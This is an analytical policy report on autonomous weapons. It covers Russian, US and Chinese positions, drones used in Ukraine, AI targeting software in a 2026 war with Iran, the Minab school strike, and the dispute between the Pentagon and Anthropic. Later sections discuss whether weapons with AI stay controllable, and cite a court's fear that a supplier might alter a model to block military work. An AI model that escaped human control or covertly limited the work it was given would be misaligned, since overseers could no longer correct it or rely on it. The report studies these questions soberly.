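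Russia's list of human weaknesses is also odd because it includes an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" alongside their mental and physical state. Some of these attitudes lead soldiers to commit crimes, but others lead them to refuse unlawful orders or to hold fire when a child appears. A weapon without a conscience would lack the attitudes that restrain soldiers as well as those that lead to crimes.

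Even low error rates would not settle the matter, because a weapon that rarely fails can still fail unpredictably, and a commander can't take precautions against failures they can't foresee. Russia partly acknowledges this by recommending safeguards that include realistic testing, operator training, and continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency. An army that applied all of these safeguards would keep a person on the loop, but Russia says only that they "could be effective" and leaves each state free to ignore them.

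### A definition without munitions

The English text of Russia's 2024 submission defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". The Russian original of the 2019 paper has almost the same definition, and where the English has "ordnance" it uses *boyepripasy*, the ordinary military word for munitions. The definition therefore excludes munitions.

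The Russian Defence Ministry's working definition, which Russia gave the GGE in 2018, is broader in one way, because it covers remotely controlled unmanned equipment as well as equipment that acts autonomously. But it too applies only to equipment "that is not a munition". The 2018 paper separately exempts unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by laser or wire, mines and unexploded ordnance, much as the US directive does. This list would be unnecessary if the definition already excluded all munitions, so in 2018 one could argue that munitions able to find their own targets might still count. That argument lost its basis when Russia dropped the list from the definitions it proposed in 2019 and 2024.

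The usual Russian term for a loitering munition, *barrazhiruyushchy boyepripas*, also includes the word for munition. The munition that hunts tanks along a road would therefore not be a lethal autonomous weapon under Russia's definition, even in its out-of-the-loop setting, and neither would Israel's Harpy. A reusable drone that ran the same software, fired a missile and flew home would count, at least under the 2024 text. In 2019 Russia opposed discussing drones in the GGE's talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that they were merely highly automated. Excluding them would have left mainly ground robots and unmanned vessels.

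Because Russia opposes any ban, its definition wouldn't change which weapons are legal. It would mainly affect what the GGE discusses, since Russia wants the talks limited to fully autonomous systems. It also narrows Russia's 2024 promise of human control, which covered weapons that fit the definition and so left out loitering munitions. The 2025 submission repeats the promise for all "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies", which would cover a loitering munition that used AI, though not an older one like the Harpy. Excluding loitering munitions may affect few Russian weapons so far. The Canadian Network for Strategic Analysis found no indication in Russian sources that the KUB, a loitering munition made by a Kalashnikov company, chooses and attacks targets by itself.

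The definition also fits badly with Russia's ideas about control. A weapon hardly operates "without any involvement of the operator" if an operator watches it continuously and can end its mission. Unless Russia means something narrower by involvement, such as steering or choosing targets, a weapon that met all of Russia's safeguards would fall outside the definition.

Russia rejects definitions based only on selecting and attacking targets, because they would include highly automated weapons that armies already use. In 2018 it added that such a definition would imply a wish to keep these functions "exclusively with humans", which it called "hardly a promising approach".

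Russia regards restrictions on autonomous weapons as premature because states haven't agreed on a definition. It says a definition must anticipate future technology, make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and not hold back civilian research. The definition must also avoid dividing weapons into "good" and "bad", which rules out the scheme that seven European states proposed in 2022 and China's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Like China, Russia can withhold its agreement to a definition and then cite the lack of one as a reason not to negotiate. But Russia also holds that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and if that law can work without an agreed definition, the lack of one is a poor reason to refuse even to discuss new rules.

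### Procedure and the consensus rule

According to Stop Killer Robots, about 30 states backed creating the GGE in 2016, and only Russia indicated that it might block consensus. Russia let the proposal pass and has since defended the GGE as the best place for the talks.

The disruption got worse after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When the GGE met less than two weeks later, the Russian delegation would not accept the agenda, so delegates held informal discussions instead. According to Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, the GGE ejected observer states, international organizations and civil society on the last day of its May 2023 session "at the insistence of Russia". The remaining states agreed after midnight that nobody must use a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war. Russia could accept this conclusion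 because it restates existing law.

In November 2023, Russia blocked the rules of procedure at the CCW's annual meeting, delaying it by more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls for a treaty by 2026*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 11 No 4* records that Russia rejected several compromises from the Argentine chair, Federico Villegas, and that the whole meeting went ahead informally. Delegates agreed on the GGE's next mandate behind closed doors. The dispute also held up work on landmines and incendiary weapons, so autonomous weapons were probably not its only cause.

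Under the new mandate, the GGE was to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Many states hoped these elements would become a treaty. Russia calls the text a "discussion mandate", and the mandate's wording allows both readings.

When other states turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution, Russia voted against their resolutions in 2023 and 2024. Its delegate argued in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that consultations in New York would undermine the GGE, which "brings together all key States" developing the technology. This argument is serious because a treaty without those states would restrain few of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. But in Geneva, where the GGE meets, any of those states can block an agreement.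 Bode et al. (2023) conclude that progress will depend on whether a group of states is ready to lead a process outside the CCW, as others did for earlier weapons bans.

Other states were obstacles too. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 12 No 1* blames "a handful of states" for blocking progress since the GGE began, and the United States also opposed negotiating new law in 2018. Russia's tactics made it easier for the other states to avoid blame.

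### The 2022 concept and the message at home

On 26 July 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for how the armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) says Russia made the concept public at the UN the following March and describes it as one of the guiding roadmaps for military AI. Bendett's *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023) calls it the ministry's only official public document on AI across the military and says it enshrines human control over "many aspects" of the technology.

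Of the documents Russia has published, the concept is the closest to the US directive. But when Russia cited it to the UN in 2025, it gave only the title and year, in a passage that said its forces obey the law of war. Russia didn't name the officials who must approve a weapon, the tests the weapon must pass or any weapon that had gone through the process. Russia's national code of ethics for AI doesn't provide these details either. Zysk notes that it covers only civilian uses.

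Russian leaders speak differently at home, where they emphasize speed. Chatham House (2021) quoted Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, as saying that Russia had to introduce AI into the weapons that would shape its future forces. In December 2022 President Putin told military leaders that the most effective weapons operated "quickly and almost automatically", according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022), and he wanted more AI at every level of military decision-making. In February 2025 First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that Russian weapons already used neural networks, mainly to process data but also for the "rapid destruction of targets", according to www1.ru's *Neural Networks Integrated into Russian Weapons for Effective Target Destruction* (2025). None of the three mentioned human control in these remarks.

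In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the American research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they were faster, more accurate and more selective. Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the Defence Ministry's AI directorate, told TASS (2022) that "a war of the future is a war of machines", but stressed that this was still some way off.

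These statements don't contradict Russia's diplomatic position, which allows almost any degree of automation. But the diplomats are more confident about accuracy than some of the military's own experts. Bendett describes Defence Ministry researchers who doubt that AI can copy a commander's judgment, since it learns from a limited sample and can't go beyond it. They say a person's lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

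Defence Ministry officials also say at home that the final decision always belongs to a human commander. Bendett describes keeping a human in the loop as the ministry's guiding approach to research and development. If the officials mean that a person approves each target, they are promising more than Russia's diplomats have offered in Geneva.

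## Autonomous weapons in use since 2022 and what officials say about the operator

In October and November 2025, Ukraine intercepted Russian attack drones that had no modem or other radio link, so after launch nobody could have approved a target or called them back. These drones are the best evidence so far that one of the three powers has used a weapon with the human out of the loop. Such weapons still seem rare. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not widely.

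The table lists the main systems that the three countries have used or shown since 2022.

| System | What it does without a person | Evidence | What officials say about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone | Follows and hits a target that its operator picked, even if the link fails | Fairly strong: a simple function on a very common drone | A human commander always makes the final decision (said of Russian forces in general) |
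| Lancet, a Russian loitering munition | May steer itself in the last seconds | Mixed: one operator describes it, Ukrainian specialists doubt it in one case | As above |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Reportedly searches for, selects and attacks targets | Strong that late models have no link, weaker that they choose targets | As above |
| Replicator drones, United States | Little is public | Very thin | Humans will always be in control |
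| Maven Smart System, American targeting software | Combines data and helps to choose targets and weapons, but fires nothing | Strong: senior officials confirm it | Humans are "always in the loop" |
| Chinese drones and armed robot dogs | Little is public | Parades, exercises and advertising | Weapons "must be under human control" |

### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone sends its camera picture to the operator by radio, and the operator sends steering commands back the same way. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Armies put jammers near the things they most want to protect, so the link often fails in the last stretch before the target. The drone must then finish the attack without the operator or be lost. Jammers also block satellite navigation, so a drone on a long flight may not reach the right area.

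Some drones avoid radio jamming without AI by trailing a long optical fibre that carries their signals. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that the fibre adds weight and reduces their range and payload.

The Molniya uses software instead. Russian volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, before the state paid for mass production. The operator finds a target on the video and locks on to it. The software then tracks the target by its contrast and movement, corrects the flight path, and continues the attack even if the link to the operator fails. It doesn't classify what it follows, so it can't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

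A person still selects the Molniya's target, and the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US definitions. But once the link has failed, nobody can cancel the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version has this software. The first model reportedly cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, observers counted roughly 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 and 400 of the Lancet. The most common AI on these Russian drones may therefore be the kind that leaves the choice of target to the operator.

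This method works only if the operator sees the target before the jamming starts. On a flight of 50 kilometres over defended territory, the link may fail long before the operator sees a target. An army can send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is little use against moving targets, or let software look for a target. Jamming is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person has begun, but a weaker one for letting it begin an attack, because the army could also use fibre-optic cable, accept more losses or keep to fixed targets.

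### Russian drones in Ukraine

The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, is linked to Kalashnikov and describes the weapon's AI only in broad terms. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a function called "Ira" during the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". ZALA Aero also says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds the target and people at a ground station select it, so the Lancet has a human in the loop even if "Ira" does all that the operator described.

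In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the parts in the V2U, a Russian drone, and described its key feature as the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer is a Jetson Orin, a small commercial AI module from the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese circuit board. To navigate under jamming, it compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says some of Ukraine's own long-range drones reportedly match terrain too.

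UNITED24 Media reported that an operator could fly early V2U drones manually over a Ukrainian mobile network. CSIS says that the V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November did not.

The best evidence that the drones chose their targets is their software. Recovered V2Us reportedly run a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, which would be of little use to a drone that only had to reach a fixed point. The missing modem shows that nobody controlled the later drones in flight, but they could still have been flying to coordinates set before launch. The powerful computer is also inconclusive, because navigating by camera needs one too. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, but other experts could fairly easily expose a false claim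 about the modem if they examined the wreckage.

CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones. That is possible, but V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones. It is also uncertain whether V2Us coordinate by recognizing markings painted on each other's wings, which CSIS calls an inference.

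CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, with civilian casualties. The Institute for the Study of War was more sceptical in June 2025, finding that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. Both may be right, since the institute wrote before Ukraine found V2Us without modems.

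Evidence for other Russian systems is weaker. A Ukrainian official called the Shahed MS001, a Russian version of an Iranian attack drone, a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. The drone has the same Nvidia module, but many harmless machines use it too. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, and that they are not available in Russia. The company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that any had reached the front.

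Russia's new unmanned forces grew out of units that depend heavily on skilled operators. In August 2024 the Defence Ministry set up Rubicon, a centre that trains other units as well as fighting, and it absorbed several experienced volunteer teams. That December the defence minister announced a separate branch for unmanned systems, with Rubicon as its leading formation. The branch may open its own academy as early as 2027. Russia expects to need about a million drone specialists by 2030, including civilians, which suggests it doesn't expect software to replace operators soon.

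The Defence Ministry's assurance that a human commander always makes the final decision fits the Molniya and the Lancet. It fits the late V2U only if "final decision" means the decision to launch. Russia's diplomats promised in 2025 to keep all weapons with AI under human control, but an operator can't switch off a drone that has no receiver. Russia could reply that it controls the V2U by limiting its area and flight time before launch. That would be consistent with its position in Geneva, but outsiders can't check whether such limits exist. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 wouldn't change this, because it exempts defence.

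### The Replicator programme

There is much less evidence from Replicator, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy autonomous weapons in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the new directive that January, announced the program in August 2023. The goal was to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control. Experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially when the weapons operate in swarms.

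Replicator missed its target. Its former director, T.S. Allen, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" by the summer of 2025 and suggested that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) also concluded that the programme had apparently fielded only hundreds, though the exact number is secret. If so, Russia launched more Molniya-2s in one month than Replicator delivered in two years. The comparison is slightly unfair to the United States, because Russia's volunteers could build with foam and plywood and test their designs in combat.

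The Wall Street Journal found that some Replicator systems were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that others were unfinished or existed only as ideas when the Pentagon chose them, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. Without such software, each drone or small group needs its own operator, so people may have stayed closely involved in Replicator partly because the technology to replace them wasn't ready.

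The Pentagon has since moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. According to Breaking Defense, the group is working on larger one-way attack drones. The Pentagon has said so little about what Replicator's drones do after launch that outsiders can't compare them with the V2U.

### Targeting software in the war with Iran

The American AI with the clearest record in combat is decision-support software, which does not fire weapons. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Pentagon used such software in Operation Epic Fury, its part of the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Maven, built by Palantir, combines data from many sources. The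 military also reportedly used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, and NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

That averages one attack every 86 seconds. The time spent considering each target may have been different, because many people can review targets at once and planners often prepare lists long before a war. To judge how carefully people decided, one would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long each spent, and how often they rejected a target.

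Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI turned work that used to take hours or days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop. He didn't name any systems. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

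Cooper promised more than the Pentagon's directive requires. The statements seem plausible, since Maven can't launch a missile. But if software produces a target in seconds and an analyst needs an hour to confirm it, commanders must either wait or accept less checking.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that the software makes attacks more accurate and less harmful, as its supporters say. A rise in deaths after the Pentagon adopted Maven wouldn't show that Maven caused it, because wars differ in where and how intensely armies fight. But people who claim that the software protects civilians should have to prove it.

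### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and was part of the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

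Within two weeks, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, a US official told Michigan Public (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the attack relied on outdated targeting data, and argues that this shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the attack to a probable intelligence error in the target list.

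Later reports explained how such an error could go uncorrected. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets didn't know. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, said the Pentagon's list of protected sites was widely known to be out of date. The office updating it stopped work after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. In July, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

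AI's role in this is much less clear. According to Air Force Times, former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame" because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Their account suggests that AI did not invent the target. It doesn't establish whether Maven or Claude put the building forward, ranked it above other targets or recommended the weapon, or what the person who approved the strike saw and for how long. Amnesty International asked investigators to examine what part AI may have played at each step, and the Associated Press's long reconstruction doesn't mention AI.

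An old entry on a target list could have led to the same strike without any AI. Software could still have contributed by speeding up every step except verification, which would have made checking old entries the slowest part of the campaign. The CNN report is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In that account, the platform displayed a warning and people chose to ignore it, which complicates the usual worry that people trust machines too much. If Cooper was right that humans always make the final decision, a person approved this strike too. Keeping a human in the loop didn't protect the children in Minab, apparently because the approval rested on the same bad data.

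The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab school strike, which makes these questions harder to resolve. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Four months after Minab, President Trump said he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, and Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

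In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, at Lamerd. The two strikes killed at least 178 civilians, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This can be consistent with the reports of outdated data, because planners can deliberately target a building that they wrongly believe is military. The mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which doesn't require planners to have known that the building was a school.

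### Chinese systems in parades, exercises and exports

There is no comparable evidence for China, whose army hasn't fought a major war since 1979. The public sees its new systems mostly where the government or a manufacturer controls what is shown. In September 2025 a military parade in Beijing included uncrewed combat aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater drones. Trucks carried the aircraft past the stands, so spectators could see them but couldn't learn who or what would choose their targets.

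In May 2024, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during joint training with Cambodia. A person steered it by remote control. A Chinese soldier said on film that such robots could take over scouting from troops, identify the enemy and strike the target, but he didn't mention who would decide to fire. The footage is consistent with China's promise to keep weapons under human control, but it doesn't show how the army would use the robot if an enemy jammed its control link.

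It is also hard to judge how much control a person has over a drone swarm. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, a state-owned manufacturer displayed the Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to release many smaller ones. One person can't steer dozens of drones by hand, so a swarm needs software to keep them apart and divide tasks among them. The operator could still approve every target, but observers can't tell from an air show or a formation flight whether that is intended.

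Foreign buyers have used Chinese Wing Loong and CH-4 armed drones in combat in Libya, Iraq and elsewhere, but crews on the ground fly these aircraft and fire their weapons. The strongest claim about autonomy in Chinese exports came from Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, who said in November 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes on selected targets. The Pentagon has a reason to take such advertisements at face value, although manufacturers have an obvious reason to exaggerate what their drones can do.

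## The rewriting of US policy, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 directive still seems to be the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently neither published a new version nor explained the delay. It may have finished one and kept it secret, though it released both earlier versions.

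There is no new text to compare with the old one, so the best guides to American policy are a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, a legal dispute with an AI company, Trump's order and two draft laws. These are mostly about who may limit the Pentagon's use of AI. Only the draft laws cover in any detail how people should be involved in an attack.

### The "AI-first" memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the US military to become an "AI-first" force, in a memorandum issued under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War (2026). He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with six months to produce a first demonstration. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technologists try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, software that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".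 A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth put speed first, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend. This is probably a sensible trade-off for software that drafts supply orders, but in a weapon, imperfect alignment can mean an attack on the wrong people, which is the kind of failure the directive is meant to make less likely. The memorandum doesn't distinguish between these uses, and its public text mentions neither the directive nor human judgment.

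Some of the memorandum's orders are hard to reconcile with the directive. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The directive requires retesting whenever a weapon changes, and a month is very little time for that, especially if the change is a large new model. Both rules can be followed if the newest models are used only for office work and planning, but the memorandum does not limit them to those uses.

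Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The directive's senior review is mostly not required by statute, but it is unclear from the memorandum whether the board could waive it, as the Deputy Secretary can. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records a legal requirement to notify Congress of waivers under the directive, so a waiver the board issued under its own power might not have to be reported.

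The contract provisions caused trouble first. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until about 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models free of company policies "that may limit lawful military applications". AI companies commonly forbid some uses of their products, but under the new clause the only limits would be the law and the Pentagon's own policies.

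### The dispute with Anthropic

ASIS International noted that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already had a contract that conflicted with the new clause. Anthropic had signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 February 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use.

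Anthropic argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons need guardrails that don't exist yet. It didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. It offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but by its account the Pentagon didn't accept. It also said that, as far as it knew, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's use of its models.

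The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes and threatened to remove the model from its systems. It also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. When Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security and labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the Pentagon remove a company's products and keep contractors from using them in its work.

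The war with Iran began the day after the deadline, and the military reportedly used Claude in the first 24 hours. This fits Anthropic's claim that its restrictions hadn't hindered the military. It also helps explain the Pentagon's alarm, since it was relying on a supplier it had just fallen out with to help fight a war.

The Pentagon had used two legal grounds for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon considered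 necessary and allowed by contract. The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make military policy, because voters can hold an elected government, but not a software company, accountable for how the army fights. Katsas's concern also has some basis, since a supplier usually keeps updating software after the sale, which it doesn't do with artillery shells. But a company that won't sell a product for a use it considers unsafe isn't making policy for the army, which can buy from someone else. The California ruling dealt with the government's decision to go beyond changing suppliers and punish the company for criticizing it.

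Neither court's reported reasoning depended on whether AI is ready to operate a weapon. In principle, the directive's tests and senior review should establish whether it is, and a supplier that trusted this process would have less reason to insist on its own restriction. The January memorandum gave suppliers less reason to trust it, because the memorandum listed testing among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

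Other AI companies that sell to the Pentagon face the same demand. Anthropic said the Pentagon would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use". American law doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a company that accepts the clause without further conditions could be agreeing to its technology being used in autonomous weapons that have passed legal review. The remaining safeguards are mostly Pentagon policy. ASIS International warned that the Pentagon could change its policies to allow fully autonomous weapons, but the directive already permits them after senior review. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by ASIS International, thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable if Congress had legislated on this. That seems right, although a law that allowed autonomous weapons would not have resolved Anthropic's doubts about reliability.

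### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump ordered a new directive on 5 June 2026 as part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum replaces one from the Biden administration and, according to DefenseScoop (2026), reverses several of that administration's oversight requirements.

The memorandum's one instruction on autonomous weapons gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires the Pentagon to review it every year after that. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and agree with the memorandum's other policies. Trump didn't specify which clauses to change, so Hegseth could comply by adding a few sentences about AI, or he could remove the senior review and rewrite the standard of human judgment. The memorandum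 also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret even after the updated directive appears.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the annual review ties the directive to a "moving technological baseline". The Pentagon could previously wait up to ten years between revisions, which is too long for AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But a major weapon takes years to develop, so if the directive changed every year, the rules could change several times for its designers between the two stages of senior review. A yearly review that usually left the text unchanged would avoid this.

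Trump's memorandum requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". This brings back a word that the 2023 revision of the directive had cut in several places. Unlike the directive, the new definition covers software that only recommends targets, because it applies to all AI. But it leaves out autonomous weapons that don't use AI, such as the Harpy.

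The definition also doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an attack. The munition that hunts tanks along a road would meet the definition with a person on the loop. With the human out of the loop, the army could still argue that it monitors "outcomes" by inspecting the wreckage and takes corrective action by fixing the next munition's software. On a stricter reading, nobody can monitor the "operation" of a munition that has no radio link. Both readings are possible, and the updated directive could settle the matter by requiring that correction be possible before the weapon strikes.

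Trump was much more precise about control over suppliers. The agencies must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last at most a year. The basic rule is reasonable, since no army would buy a missile that its manufacturer could switch off during a war. It is less clear how the rule applies to some AI models that refuse certain requests because of how their makers trained them. The Pentagon could treat such a refusal as a company preventing use of the system.

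The memorandum mentions human oversight only when it says that America's competitors have used AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It doesn't name the competitors, give evidence, or explain what level of oversight would be appropriate for American weapons. The late V2U drones, which Russia launched without any radio link, support the charge against Russia fairly well. China has no comparable record of using such weapons in combat, and its official papers say that weapons must stay under human control. The claim serves the same purpose as the speeches of the 2010s, in which each government used its rivals' supposed intentions as a reason to go faster.

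### "Always in the loop"

The Pentagon official who told NOTUS in June 2026 that the directive has always kept an operator in the loop also said, more broadly, that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

The directive does not require an operator to approve every target. If it did, no weapon could operate as the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon describes, and the directive's senior review would have little purpose.

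The wording "critical operational decisions" would let the Pentagon defend the statement by counting the launch as the critical decision. Horowitz described this confusion between levels of command. Admiral Cooper's similar claim in April was only about targeting software, but the official in June applied the phrase to autonomous capabilities in general, some of which can attack on their own.

The official ended the statement by saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. This agrees with the directive and with the guiding principles that the United States endorsed in 2019.

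A press statement doesn't bind the Pentagon, and the official didn't promise to put the rule into the update. The Pentagon could add one sentence to the directive requiring an operator to approve each target. But such a rule would forbid the automatic modes of ship defences like the Phalanx and conflict with the position that American diplomats have defended in Geneva for years.

### Senator Gallego's questions

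Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after Trump signed the order. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He worried that 90 days was too short to analyse the risks, and that an order to remove "unnecessary barriers" would weaken testing.

Gallego's most original argument was that if an American autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the host country might restrict or end American access to its ports, airfields or airspace. An enemy could try to bring this about by feeding false signals to a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the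 Replicator programme, had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

This is a good argument to make to a department that wants to move fast, because it presents safeguards as a military asset. It is also plausible, since the directive already lists jamming and decoys among the causes of failure, and an enemy would only need to make the weapon hit the wrong target once in the wrong country, rather than defeat it. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. In the week after the letter, NOTUS reported that he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office.

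### The draft laws in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Much of the text on autonomous weapons came from a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The table compares the draft's main provisions with the directive and Trump's order.

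| | 2023 directive | NSPM-11 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for human involvement | Designs must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | AI must be "controllable" | Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment |
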